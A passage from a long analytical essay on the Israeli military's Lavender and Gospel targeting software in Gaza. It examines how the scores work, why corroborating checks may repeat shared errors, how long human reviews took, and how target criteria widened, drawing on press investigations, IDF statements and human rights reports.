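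Changing the estimate of how many militants the army knows of would change the size of the scores but not their order. A ranking can therefore help an analyst decide whom to investigate first, even if a score of 80 does not mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant. To read Lavender's ratings as probabilities, the IDF would have had to investigate a group of people rated around 80 and find that about 80 percent of them were militants. It is not publicly known whether anyone did this.

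Staff can check these tools by taking a random sample of high-scoring people and investigating them by other means, even if nobody can explain how the software produced each score. Human Rights Watch therefore goes too far in arguing that the method relies "to a large degree on unsubstantiated guesswork" and that such tools are impossible to check.

Its objection to using the scores to identify lawful targets is stronger. A score measures how much someone resembles known militants, but whether he is a lawful target depends on whether he belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. The civil defence worker in the village does resemble residents 1 and 2, so even a perfect measurement of the resemblance would give him the same score. Human Rights Watch says that forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on the output without enough scrutiny or further information,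 and civilians came to harm. It does not claim that calculating such a score is itself a violation.

Human Rights Watch did not have access to Lavender and inferred its method from the colonel's presentation, Sariel's book and press reports. The presentation is good evidence for the system the colonel described, but it is less certain whether Lavender worked the same way.

### What Gospel gives the analyst

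The IDF describes Gospel's output more openly than Lavender's. It says the tool suggests that analysts focus their research on objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". "Greater" implies that the software ranks some buildings above others, although it need not have learned to do this from examples. A fixed rule would be enough, such as flagging any house that two wanted men visit in the same week. Human Rights Watch thinks Gospel probably also uses positive unlabelled learning, but acknowledges that less is known about Gospel than about Lavender.

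According to +972 Magazine, Gospel can "generate" targets almost automatically. A source who had worked in the target division said, "We prepare the targets automatically and work according to a checklist", in a passage republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The IDF presents a suggestion as the start of an analyst's research, but this source describes staff completing a nearly finished product.

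RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* gives some support to the source's version. It cites reports that Gospel gives brigades and divisions the locations of militants in a form they can act on, along with the likely number of civilian casualties. It also says the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. If Gospel only pointed to places worth researching, it would produce no targeting recommendation for the analyst to match.

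A human check can still be serious when the goal is a complete match between the analyst's conclusion and Gospel's recommendation. An analyst who reaches his conclusion before seeing the recommendation could expose a mistake by disagreeing with it, but one who sees the recommendation first may look for reasons to agree.

The two accounts could also describe the same output. An analyst with a day to study a location, its supporting records and a casualty estimate can treat them as a starting point, but an analyst with only a few minutes has to treat them as a nearly finished target. The IDF had other software for planning strikes, including Fire Factory, which Sylvia says the IDF first used in combat in 2021 to plan airstrikes faster.

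### What the word "database" leaves open

A database can hold a score the way it holds a phone number. A separate program could calculate the scores overnight, and an analyst could then search for everyone with a score above 80 as easily as for everyone on a certain street.

How analysts used the database matters more than what the IDF calls it. The database helps with cross-referencing if an analyst looks up a man he already suspects, but if he asks for the people with the highest scores, he may get names that no analyst had considered. The IDF describes only the first use of Lavender, since it says the tools direct analysts to information relevant to their "ongoing research".

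B.'s explanation of why the army needed Lavender supports the latter. He said intelligence staff did not know who the junior operatives were. They could hardly have looked up people they did not know. The IDF's files may have held more names than B. realized, since it lists enemy documents among its sources and a captured membership roll could supply thousands of names without any scoring. But the IDF has not offered this explanation for the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked.

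The IDF has not said what rule it used to include people in the database. It told the Guardian that the database produced information "on the military operatives of terrorist organizations", but also that it was not a list of confirmed operatives. Some of the people in it must therefore have been unconfirmed, and there must have been some rule for including them. The rule could have been a score, or something simpler, such as a phone call to a known operative.

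Several official assurances would be true whether or not the tools calculate a score. The IDF says that the tools do not generate intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise access. That could still be true of a tool that calculates a score from records the analyst could open himself, even though the score would add information that none of those records contains. In October 2026, Fabian reports, the IDF wrote that Lavender "is not a database of targets approved to strike". This denies one use of the database but leaves open whether it ranked people.

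Only the IDF's denial of April 2024 addresses the score directly, and the colonel's lecture is evidence against it. An intelligence official also told the Washington Post, in comments the NZ Herald republished, that an officer had to sign off on any recommendations from the IDF's "big data processing" systems. That fits poorly with the idea of a simple store of records, although "recommendations" may have been the newspaper's word and the official may have been referring to Gospel.

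Settling the dispute would require knowing whether Lavender held a score or ranking for each person, and whether staff used it to select people. A list of the database's fields would answer the first question, and a log of staff searches from October and November 2023 would largely answer the second.

### What is still unknown about the software

Abraham's sources say that Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* mentions phone calls, movements and interactions. Sariel's book adds photographs, social media connections and battlefield information, though he does not call the machine he describes Lavender. Nobody has published a list of Lavender's inputs and features, or how much weight each feature carried. The number of known militants in its training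 data is also unknown, as is how often staff retrained it during the war.

Even less is public about Gospel. It may score buildings, apply fixed rules or do both. It is also unclear whether a name marked by Lavender could lead Gospel to suggest that person's house. If so, a match between the two tools might look like independent confirmation when Gospel's suggestion was based on Lavender's result.

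It is also unclear what analysts saw on their screens. A list of the calls and meetings behind a person's score would show them where to look for a mistake, which would be hard to do with only a name and a score. The IDF's rules for Gospel require analysts to examine the sources behind a suggestion, so they must have some way to find them. The IDF does not say whether Lavender showed analysts why it had linked a person to an armed group.

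## When agreement between sources is an independent check

An analyst who opens the records behind a suggestion will usually find that they agree, because the software grouped them on that basis. How strongly their agreement suggests that a man is a militant depends on how often such records would also agree about a man who is not, and the file does not show this.

### The arithmetic of a second check

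Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. If one man in twenty is a militant, the odds that a randomly chosen man is one are 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio (LR) measures how far a piece of evidence should move those odds. It is the share of militants for whom the evidence turns up, divided by the share of other people for whom it turns up. With two pieces of evidence, the rule is:

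posterior odds = prior odds × LR1 × LR2

The prior odds are the odds before any evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after all of it. LR1 applies to the signal that flagged the man, and LR2 to the later check. LR2 must reflect how the check performs on people the signal has already flagged. Civilians in that group are unusual because something in their records made them look like militants, and the same thing may cause the check to misidentify them too.

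In an invented population of 600,000 men, 30,000 are militants. A signal based on phone records flags 90 percent of the militants (27,000 men) and 5 percent of the civilians (28,500). Although the signal's likelihood ratio, LR1, is 18 (90 ÷ 5), only 48.6 percent of the flagged men are militants, because civilians outnumber militants 19 to 1.

Now suppose the army asks informants about each flagged man without telling them why. The informants confirm 90 percent of the militants and 5 percent of the others, and their mistakes have nothing to do with phones. LR2 is then also 18, and militants make up 94.5 percent of the men they confirm.

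Suppose instead that the army checks where the flagged phones spend the night. This also confirms 90 percent of the flagged militants, but it confirms 80 percent of the wrongly flagged men too, because most of their phones have misleading histories and the check relies on those histories again. LR2 falls to 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, and the share of militants rises only from 48.6 to 51.6 percent.

The table also includes intermediate cases. Every check in it confirms the same 24,300 militants, and the checks differ only in how many incorrect flags they repeat.

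| False flags the second check repeats | LR2 | Men confirmed | Militants among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1,425 men) | 18 | 25,725 | 94.5% |
| 20% (5,700 men) | 4.5 | 30,000 | 81.0% |
| 50% (14,250 men) | 1.8 | 38,550 | 63.0% |
| 80% (22,800 men) | 1.125 | 47,100 | 51.6% |
| 90% (25,650 men) | 1 | 49,950 | 48.6% |

A confirmed man's file looks much the same in every row, with two findings against him. An officer who mistakenly treated the phone-location check as independent would expect about one in eighteen confirmed men to be civilians, but the actual share would be almost one in two.

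Two good checks will often agree because both are right, so frequent agreement is not suspicious in itself. They are independent if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely, among civilians and among militants taken separately. Independence alone does not make a check useful. A coin toss is independent of any other check, but it confirms militants and civilians equally often, so its LR2 is 1.

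Abraham's sources say that staff often checked only that the marked person was a man. In this all-male population, that check would also have an LR2 of 1. In Gaza it could do slightly better, since it might reveal that a fighter's wife now carries his phone, but not that his brother does.

### How one mistake returns as several confirmations

In the earlier example, a schoolteacher inherits a fighter's phone number. The teacher's calls, movements, address and contacts may then appear in the fighter's file as four entries with different dates. Correcting one field, the owner's name, would remove all four from the case against the teacher.

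A file can mix several kinds of intelligence and still have this problem. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) imagines a set of reports on one militant that repeatedly mention the same location. The reports are a mix of satellite images, phone data and information from officers who handle informants. Gospel could then point the analyst to that place, probably the family home.

If the phone data, the satellite image and the informant each led to the house separately, the analyst has three independent pieces of evidence. But a satellite image of an ordinary house does not show who lives there, so somebody had to label it and may have relied on the phone data. The handler may also have asked the informant about that house because the phone had been there. If so, only the phone data identified the house, and the other two reports followed from it.

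Later steps can also use the same kind of data. Human Rights Watch says the IDF's tool for monitoring evacuation relied on phone locations. If the IDF also used phones to locate a target in a building, families whose phones were dead or switched off could be missing from both sets of data.

Mistakes about one person can spread to his relatives. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press (AP) that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, using evidence such as intercepted calls and family trees. The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, a long version of the AP's investigation, gives the example of a man whose father is a known militant. If intelligence staff wrongly classed a father as a militant, each of his sons could receive a higher score, and the brothers' scores might seem to support one another.

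The officer's description also supports the claim by Abraham's sources that Lavender scores people, which the IDF denies. However, the officer could be one of the people Abraham interviewed.

Labels can be wrong for a whole group of people. According to Fortune (2024), which relays Abraham's reporting, the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the staff who later checked Lavender's results also counted such workers as militants, they would confirm the mistake however carefully they read each record.

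### The AP's cases

An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the IDF uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). Staff can then cross-check this material with the IDF's own targeting systems, "and vice versa".

Checking each system against the other can be circular. If a mistranslated sentence leads a targeting system to mark a man, and an officer then searches the translated texts for evidence about him, the search will bring up the same sentence. The officer then has a result from each system, but both come from the same mistranslation.

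One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The AP notes that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription and translation model, sometimes invents text, including violent rhetoric. However, the company data the AP reviewed does not show which OpenAI models the IDF used, so there is no public evidence that Whisper caused any of these mistakes.

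The IDF told the AP that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. This could be a strong check if the officer listens to the recording, because he relies on his own knowledge of Arabic and has no particular reason to make the same mistake as the software. If he reads only a machine transcript of the Arabic, he can correct the translation but may miss words that the software transcribed incorrectly. According to the AP's sources, a person's profile shows when a call took place and who was on it, but reaching the audio or the translated transcript takes an extra step.

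A check can be independent of one mistake but still share another. The recording can show that a threatening sentence was about a football match, but unless the officer knows the fighter's voice, it may not show that somebody else now has the phone.

In the AP's clearest case, the officer who described the translation errors said the system had mistaken a list of high school students for a list of potential militants. He said an Excel spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" was attached to several people's profiles and was the only incriminating item in their files. The spreadsheet was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students in one area of Gaza. He said he caught the mistake.

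This case is evidence against the system and in favour of the human check. One misread document had become evidence against several people, and counting the items in their files would not have revealed the error. The officer did not need a second source, because he could see what the document was. But anyone who opened the file and could read Arabic would easily have recognized this mistake, whereas an out-of-date label on a real list of names would have been much harder to spot.

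Both accounts rest on one anonymous officer, and neither gives an error rate. The AP interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers (ABC News, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*). ABC News, Fortune and the Irish Examiner all carried this same investigation, so their agreement does not make it more reliable.

The AP's sources also said it is extremely hard to tell when AI caused a mistake, because staff combine its results with so much other intelligence. They discussed a strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. An Israeli intelligence officer thought that AI had probably pinpointed a residence and that other intelligence could have placed a person there. He said that faulty information from earlier might have flagged the wrong residence, or that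 the military might have hit the wrong vehicle.

If it was the wrong residence, intelligence that somebody was inside would not have corrected the mistake and might have seemed to confirm it. The IDF denied using AI systems during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

### Separate reviewers, same mistake

Adding reviewers does not solve the problem if they all start from the same description of a target. In late February 2026, during the American war with Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* draws on former military leaders to report that the site was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers had scrutinized. Human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the day or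 two before the strike.

An analyst had noted that the site was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures, that the military missed this note and that its systems did not communicate with one another. The case does not involve Gospel or Lavender, but it gives the IDF a good argument for cross-referencing, since a reviewer might have seen the analyst's note if the records had been better linked.

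A second piece of software may also repeat the first one's mistake. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, ran simulated targeting scenarios on models that eight companies had built separately. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, many of the models regularly mistook the Minab school for a military objective in satellite images, some from as recently as 2025.

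Software engineers have measured this effect under better controls. To make a program more reliable, they sometimes have several people write it separately and let the versions vote on each answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written from one specification. They ran each version on a million test cases and first presented the results in 1985. The individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same case substantially more often than independence would predict.

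Supporters of the method objected to the result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Several versions may still be better than one. In the invented example, the second check's LR2 may likewise be well above 1 but well below 18.

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers could not simply assume that failures in life-critical software are independent. None of these experiments measures how often errors coincided in Gaza, but they make it reasonable to ask a military that relies on two agreeing checks how it knows that the checks err independently.

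### When linking records does expose mistakes

Cross-referencing can combine independent evidence. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reports that Israeli soldiers used image recognition to find tiny changes in years of satellite footage that could suggest Hamas had dug a tunnel or buried a rocket launcher under farmland. Suppose the software flags a field, and an intercepted call also mentions digging there. The image software might mistake an irrigation ditch for a tunnel, and the translation software might mistranslate the call, but there is no obvious reason for both to be wrong about the same field in the same week.

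Linking records can also reveal contradictions that no single record contains. A phone record may place a fighter in Rafah at the moment a drone films him in Khan Younis, which suggests that he no longer has the phone. Similarly, a soldier told the AP that AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even though the owner lives elsewhere. The soldier said people had to confirm who was in the house before a strike. Recent footage of the residents could expose the mistake, but another copy of the ownership record could not.

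This works only if the software shows such conflicts to the analyst. If it adds up clues into a single score, one contradictory record may lower the score by a few points without the analyst ever seeing it. RUSI therefore argues that analysts need to know how reliable a tool's correlations are, even if the tool only manages information. It also says that, unless the software is almost certain, other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, should corroborate an identification. This is sound advice, but phone signals would add little if the identification had come from phone data.

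Analysts and commanders also need to know where each finding came from. A former senior military official told the Washington Post that reports to Israel's senior leadership did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or AI systems, which made findings difficult to evaluate, according to the copy in the NZ Herald. The files on individual targets may have been clearer than these reports. If they were not, an officer could have counted a machine's result and an analyst's summary of that result as two findings.

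### What the IDF's wording requires

The IDF makes analysts responsible for validating targets and does not claim that Gospel or Lavender does this. It says the tools cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate they are. Critics are right that cross-referencing is not validation, and the IDF agrees. It is unclear whether the IDF's rules require analysts to bring in evidence that could expose a mistake shared by the linked records.

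The IDF says the tools work only with existing intelligence. A link between two records can be new to an analyst who had never compared them, but it is not another observation of the person. The analyst should therefore not count Lavender's result as additional evidence beyond the records that produced it.

For a Gospel suggestion, the analyst has to consult further sources only "to the extent additional sources are relevant", and the IDF does not say how to judge relevance. The analyst will probably see less need for another source when the records agree than when they conflict. But records that share a mistake also agree, so the requirement offers the least protection when a mistake is hardest to notice.

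The passage on Lavender lacks even this clause and just bans relying solely on a person's inclusion in the database. Suppose Lavender includes a man because of one intercepted call. An analyst could meet the literal requirement by citing both his inclusion and the call, even though his inclusion depends on that call. The IDF adds that Lavender "complements existing processes" for identifying militants. Those processes may well draw on separate sources, but the IDF doesn't describe them.

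The IDF told the AP that the tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". The claim is plausible for mistakes caused by an analyst overlooking a record. It is much less plausible for a wrong owner's name or a bad translation repeated in all the records, unless someone checks the original recording or finds a source that does not depend on it.

The SOP could address this by requiring support from at least one source that did not contribute to the suggestion. The IDF has not published the SOP, so it may already include this rule, but the public explanation does not mention one. The drawback is that such a rule could have kept analysts from approving many junior operatives as targets. If B. is right that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war, there may have been no separate source to consult.

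## What the analyst had to check and what officers say they checked

The IDF says its SOP requires a trained and authorized analyst to identify every target, bars the analyst from relying solely on any tool, and requires an authorized intelligence officer to approve the result. An analyst who copied a name from Lavender and passed it on would therefore break these rules, even if the name turned out to be correct.

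The military's public wording doesn't specify how many sources an analyst must consult, which records he must open or how long he should spend. The clearest statements that analysts must examine the evidence on people marked by Lavender date from April 2024. The IDF told the Guardian that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. UPI (2024) quoted an IDF spokesman named Shoshani, who wrote that directives require "independent analysis" from all intelligence analysts.

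International law also requires militaries to take precautions to verify that their targets are military objectives, as Wolf explains in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*. He considers this particularly important when software helps to select targets, because the software may contribute to mistaken attacks on civilians.

In September 2026, an unnamed Israeli military source described a larger role for the approving officer. He says in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* that an intelligence officer who is not an analyst "verifies the data" and decides whether to designate the target. This is a second examination only if the officer goes back to the original intercepts rather than reading the analyst's summary.

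### The checks that Abraham's sources describe

Abraham's sources say that in earlier wars, officers who wanted to kill a Hamas commander at home first had to "incriminate" him. They cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior member of the military wing, found his address and contact details, and worked out when he was at home. They could do this for a few dozen people. After October 7 the army decided to treat every member of the military wing, tens of thousands of people, as a target, and turned to software.

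The sources say that once officers had permission to adopt Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war, they had to treat its results much like orders. Nobody required them to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

B. says officers at first made sure that "the machine didn't get confused", but later checked only that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice suggested that Lavender had made a mistake. He says he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

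B. evidently used some raw intelligence, since he talks about telling a man's voice from a woman's. With an older recording of the suspected militant, he might also have been able to tell whether the same man still had the phone. This could have caught many of the cases where a phone had changed hands, which he blames for most of Lavender's mistakes. But the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so it may have had no older recordings of many of them.

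Officers may have spent less than 20 seconds checking some targets. B. also said of the people whose houses the air force bombed at dawn, "We didn't go through them one by one". He may have meant that officers checked each name when they added it to the list, but that nobody checked again when software reported the man at home. Another source said that one day, on his own initiative, he added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system. Checking each for 20 seconds would have taken six hours and 40 minutes, and he did not say whether anyone had done so.

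Abraham's sources also disagree about when the army bombed junior militants in large numbers. One of them, "E.", said that it did so only in the first week or two of the war, and stopped mainly to save bombs. If that is right, the permission to adopt Lavender's lists came just as the practice was ending and affected few strikes. But another source said that the army expanded its target list to everyone Lavender had marked "a few weeks later", when ground forces entered Gaza. The two sources may have seen different parts of the campaign, since RUSI notes that procedures are believed to have varied between sectors and commanders. They were also speaking some months afterwards, and people tend to remember events better than their dates.

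### What the Washington Post found

*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, is based on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and some may also have spoken to Abraham. However, the investigation includes details about corroboration that are not in his article, so it probably had other witnesses too.

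Three people told the Post that analysts had long had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources before it went into the target bank, and to keep the information up to date. Two people said the rule for anyone marked by Lavender was two pieces of "human-derived intelligence", and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war.

"Human-derived" could mean that the information came from a human source, such as an informant. An informant who did not know about Lavender's result would be an independent check on it. It could also mean intelligence produced by a person rather than an algorithm, such as an analyst's note on an intercepted call. If Lavender had used the same call, the note would add little. The Post's account fits either meaning, so the old rule may have been much stronger or only a little stronger than the one that replaced it.

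If the pieces of evidence really were independent, going from one confirmation to none would matter far more than going from two to one. In the earlier invented population, civilians would make up 0.3 percent of the flagged men with two equally good independent confirmations, 5.5 percent of those with one, and 51.4 percent of all flagged men if no confirmation were required.

One of the Post's sources similarly accepted that early in the war "they cut the work in half", but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work". An intelligence officer, whom the Post also calls a soldier, said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was a man.

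The officer's account suggests that some soldiers skipped a check that the army still required. The other person, like Abraham's sources, describes what the army required. Both accounts could be true of different units or weeks.

The Post also reported that vetting a target recommended by Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours in the early days of the war. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, and five hours could allow for a serious examination. This gives the IDF's account some support, but the Post does not report how many targets were vetted near either end of that range.

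The table sets out who supports each claim and what period it covers.

| Claim | Who supports it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A target needed two independent sources | Three people, to the Post | Before the war |
| The army cut the corroboration required for Lavender from two pieces to one | Two people, to the Post | From the outset of the war |
| Some soldiers attacked people without any corroboration | One soldier, to the Post | During the war, not dated more closely |
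| Officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining raw data | Abraham's "sources", including B. | From about two weeks into the war |
| The only check was that the target was a man | Abraham's "sources", including B., and one person to the Post | The first weeks, according to Abraham; "at certain times", according to the Post |
| A check took about 20 seconds | B., about his own work | After the fuller early checks ended |
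| Vetting took three minutes to five hours | The Post, which gives no number of sources | Early days of the war |

The soldier also described a check that might have shown when someone else had a fighter's phone. He told the Post that the IDF obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes, by a method he declined to describe, and that facial recognition software compared them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. If a fighter had given his phone to his brother, the brother's face should not have matched. This was a better check of identity than listening for a male voice because a person's face does not depend on the phone's history.

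However, a match could not show that the man in the picture was a militant. The soldier thought the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was confirming whether the people were still active members. If Lavender had wrongly marked a civil defence worker, the software would recognize him correctly without revealing the mistake.

The IDF told the Post that claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark", and that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate. This is a reasonable argument for giving analysts better tools, but it does not rebut the claim that the army stopped requiring a second piece of evidence, because an analyst with excellent software can still be told to check only the target's sex.

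### The dispute inside Israeli intelligence

Some intelligence officers had doubts about the software years before the war. Two people told the Post that an audit had found a language-processing tool's predictions to be less accurate than a human officer's would have been. This may be the same audit that revealed the confusion over watermelons. Other officers worried that colleagues gave the software's predictions too much weight.

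According to the Post, an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. If this also worked in Lavender, B. could probably have looked at the reasons for a result, which would make the short check a choice rather than a limit of the software. The feature would not have helped senior commanders, who read reports that did not distinguish between algorithms and human sources. One former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew the difference.

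Three people said that Unit 8200 had also cut Arabic language specialists and removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, according to one person, 60 percent of its employees worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Cutting Arabic specialists could have weakened the human check, because someone has to understand Arabic to notice that software has mistranslated a call. But the percentage does not show how many Arabic speakers were left, or how many of them worked on targets.

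Some of these critics may have had personal reasons to complain, since the changes took away people's influence and, in some cases, their jobs. Two former senior commanders also blamed the focus on AI for Israel's failure to foresee the October 7 attack, and that broader grievance could have affected what they said about targeting. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, is harder to dismiss as an opponent of the technology because he thinks Western militaries must adopt AI. He told the Post that AI had made the work faster but, in his view, not better.

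The Post also spoke to a supporter of the technology, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research organization in Washington. He said that when the IDF's intelligence division briefed him in 2021, it emphasized its rigorous systems for checking recommendations. The briefing is evidence that the IDF had such systems, or at least said it did, before any dispute over Lavender, but it took place two years before the weeks in question.

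### Another report of 20 seconds

The investigation *Data-driven deaths*, which the Emirati newspaper The National published in July 2025, also reports that Israel operates "a 20-second decision review" for a "time constrained target" (TCT) once AI has picked someone out. The military can attack such a target only for a short time, for example because he is about to leave a building.

The review described in The National takes place after the system has found a person whom the military may soon lose track of, whereas B. spent 20 seconds confirming the sex of someone on a list, possibly long before a strike. If the newspaper had learned of this review from someone who carried it out, its report would be separate evidence of hurried decisions at a later stage, but it still would not confirm what B. did with Lavender's lists.

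The list of findings gives no source for the 20-second figure. The newspaper says it spoke to security sources and experts and looked at open-source intelligence. One named expert, Chris Daniels, is a former British army officer who works for a machine-learning company and has connections in the Israeli military. He relays what he has been told about how much error is tolerated in Israeli command rooms. Another, David Kovar, has contracts with the US Department of Defense. He says the Israelis "weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets, which would mean no human review rather than a 20-second one.

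The National also repeats the figure of 37,000 and describes the tracking software Where's Daddy?, both of which Abraham had reported 15 months earlier. The 20-second figure may have come from his article too, with a new military term added. Without a source who knew about the review first-hand, The National's claim should not count as independent confirmation of B.'s figure.

The newspaper's individual cases do not help establish it either. Mohsen Obeid lost his parents and three sisters in May 2024 when a bomb hit their building less than three minutes after two young men had gone in. The newspaper writes that AI had "almost certainly" given the men a high suspicion score, but presents no record of one. If they were the targets, the military had less than three minutes to confirm that they were inside and consider who else was. Before that, it may have spent days identifying them or no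 time at all.

### How long 37,000 reviews would take

B. said that Lavender, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as possible targets. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total, compared with 18,500 hours for half-hour reviews.

These totals are easier to judge when divided among the staff. The Post reported that the "target factory" had about 300 soldiers and operated around the clock, and that many of its analysts had to vet recommendations. If 100 of the 300 did only this work, in 12-hour shifts, they would provide 1,200 hours of review a day.

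| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | Time for 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 1.5 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 154 days |

The figure of 37,000 counts the people Lavender marked, not those whom officers reviewed or the army attacked. B. also said the total changed constantly with the score threshold. The table therefore shows only how much work a full review of the largest list would have involved.

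On these assumptions, analysts could have spent half an hour reviewing each person on the list, but this would have taken about two weeks while commanders were demanding new targets every day. Five hours per person was not feasible. One of Abraham's sources argued that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". He was probably right about the full pre-war procedure, but that does not explain why the alternative had to be 20 seconds.

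The army could also have reviewed only the people it was about to attack. By November 10 it had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 7,500 hours, or about 214 hours a day over 35 days, which 18 analysts could have covered in 12-hour shifts. Lavender's targets were only some of the 15,000, so reviewing those alone would have taken fewer people.

This would have been harder to organize in practice, because officers did not know in advance whom they would attack. They put hundreds of names into tracking software and waited to see who came home. A half-hour review that began when a man arrived might have given him time to leave. But Abraham's sources say that the army usually bombed these men at night, and B. recalls the air force coming at five in the morning for houses that officers had already marked. If a man was home for the night, there would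 often have been time for a half-hour review.

B.'s workload makes it doubtful that the number of targets alone forced him to check them so quickly. If "dozens" a day meant 60, he spent 20 minutes a day on these checks. At ten minutes each, they would have filled a ten-hour shift. He presumably had other work, and he says the short check "saved a lot of time", but he was at least partly choosing how to use his day.

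RUSI suggests that short reviews probably resulted from pressure to produce targets, fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. B. does recall superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets". But if the protocol asked him only to confirm the target's sex, as he says, then even a rested and sceptical officer could have followed it in 20 seconds.

### When a short review is enough

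A quick check can be adequate if the target has already been investigated thoroughly. Suppose analysts spent weeks using an informant and several intercepted calls to establish that a man commands a Hamas company, and a senior officer and a lawyer approved the file. When a drone later finds him, the officer on duty may only need to confirm that this is the same man and that nothing in the file has changed, which could take a minute or less.

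RUSI calls this tracking a "banked" target, as distinct from dynamic targeting, in which a military identifies and strikes someone in real time. The IDF apparently moved towards dynamic strikes as it used up its banked targets. An officer could therefore spend as long on each target as before, even though less earlier work had gone into it.

The sources told Abraham that checking the target's sex was the only human supervision before the army bombed the homes of suspected junior militants, and that nobody had to examine the raw intelligence. If they are right, there was usually no analyst's file for B. to rely on. His account would be much less alarming if his 20 seconds were the second look that the IDF's rule requires, after an analyst had examined the evidence. That is possible in principle, because B. was a senior officer and called himself "a stamp of approval".

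Lavender's collection of records could not replace such a file. Analysts may have assessed each record when it arrived, as the IDF says they did, without asking whether the records together showed that this man was a militant. Opinio Juris makes the same distinction, warning that "data aggregation is not 'analysis'". If nobody had opened the sources with that question in mind, even an experienced officer could not make up for it in a 20-second review.

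A brief check is more useful for rejecting a target than for confirming one. The officer who found the school exam list among his unit's evidence knew something was wrong as soon as he read it. Hearing a woman's voice could be enough to stop B. from approving a target. But hearing a man's voice did little to confirm one, because it was also consistent with most of the errors Lavender could make.

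Some of Abraham's sources defended the practice on different grounds. One said that mistakes "were treated statistically", meaning that officers could accept a result they weren't sure of because they believed Lavender was right often enough overall. An army can use a good sample to estimate what share of its targets are mistakes, but not to identify which ones. The defence also conflicts with the IDF's own rule that an analyst must examine the evidence about each person before anyone may treat him as a target.

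## Who counted as a target and what later approvers examined

An analyst can carry out a check properly and still approve the wrong people if the criterion is too broad. If he only has to confirm that a man works for Hamas, a traffic policeman would pass, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. Even if the analyst spent a whole day on the file and found two independent sources, both would correctly confirm that the policeman was on Hamas's payroll. The sources could reveal the mistake only if the analyst had to ask whether the man belonged to the military wing.

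### From senior commanders to everyone on the list

Abraham's sources say that in earlier wars the term "human target" meant a senior military operative, whom the army could kill at home even with civilians around. After October 7, the army extended the term to everyone in Hamas's military wing. One source called the added people "garbage targets" because they mattered so little in the fighting.

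This change did not by itself put civilians on the list. Under the IDF's definition, any member of an organized armed group is a lawful target, and A., who criticizes the policy, agrees that the army may kill any Hamas soldier. But the change should have made officers less willing to accept civilian deaths, because killing a junior operative offers a smaller military advantage.

In the first two weeks, the sources say, officers entered "several thousand" people into the tracking software. These were members of the Nukhba (Hamas's special forces), anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. A few weeks later, according to one source, the list had grown to include everyone Lavender had marked, including some minors. Operatives were normally over 17, the source said, "but that was not a condition".

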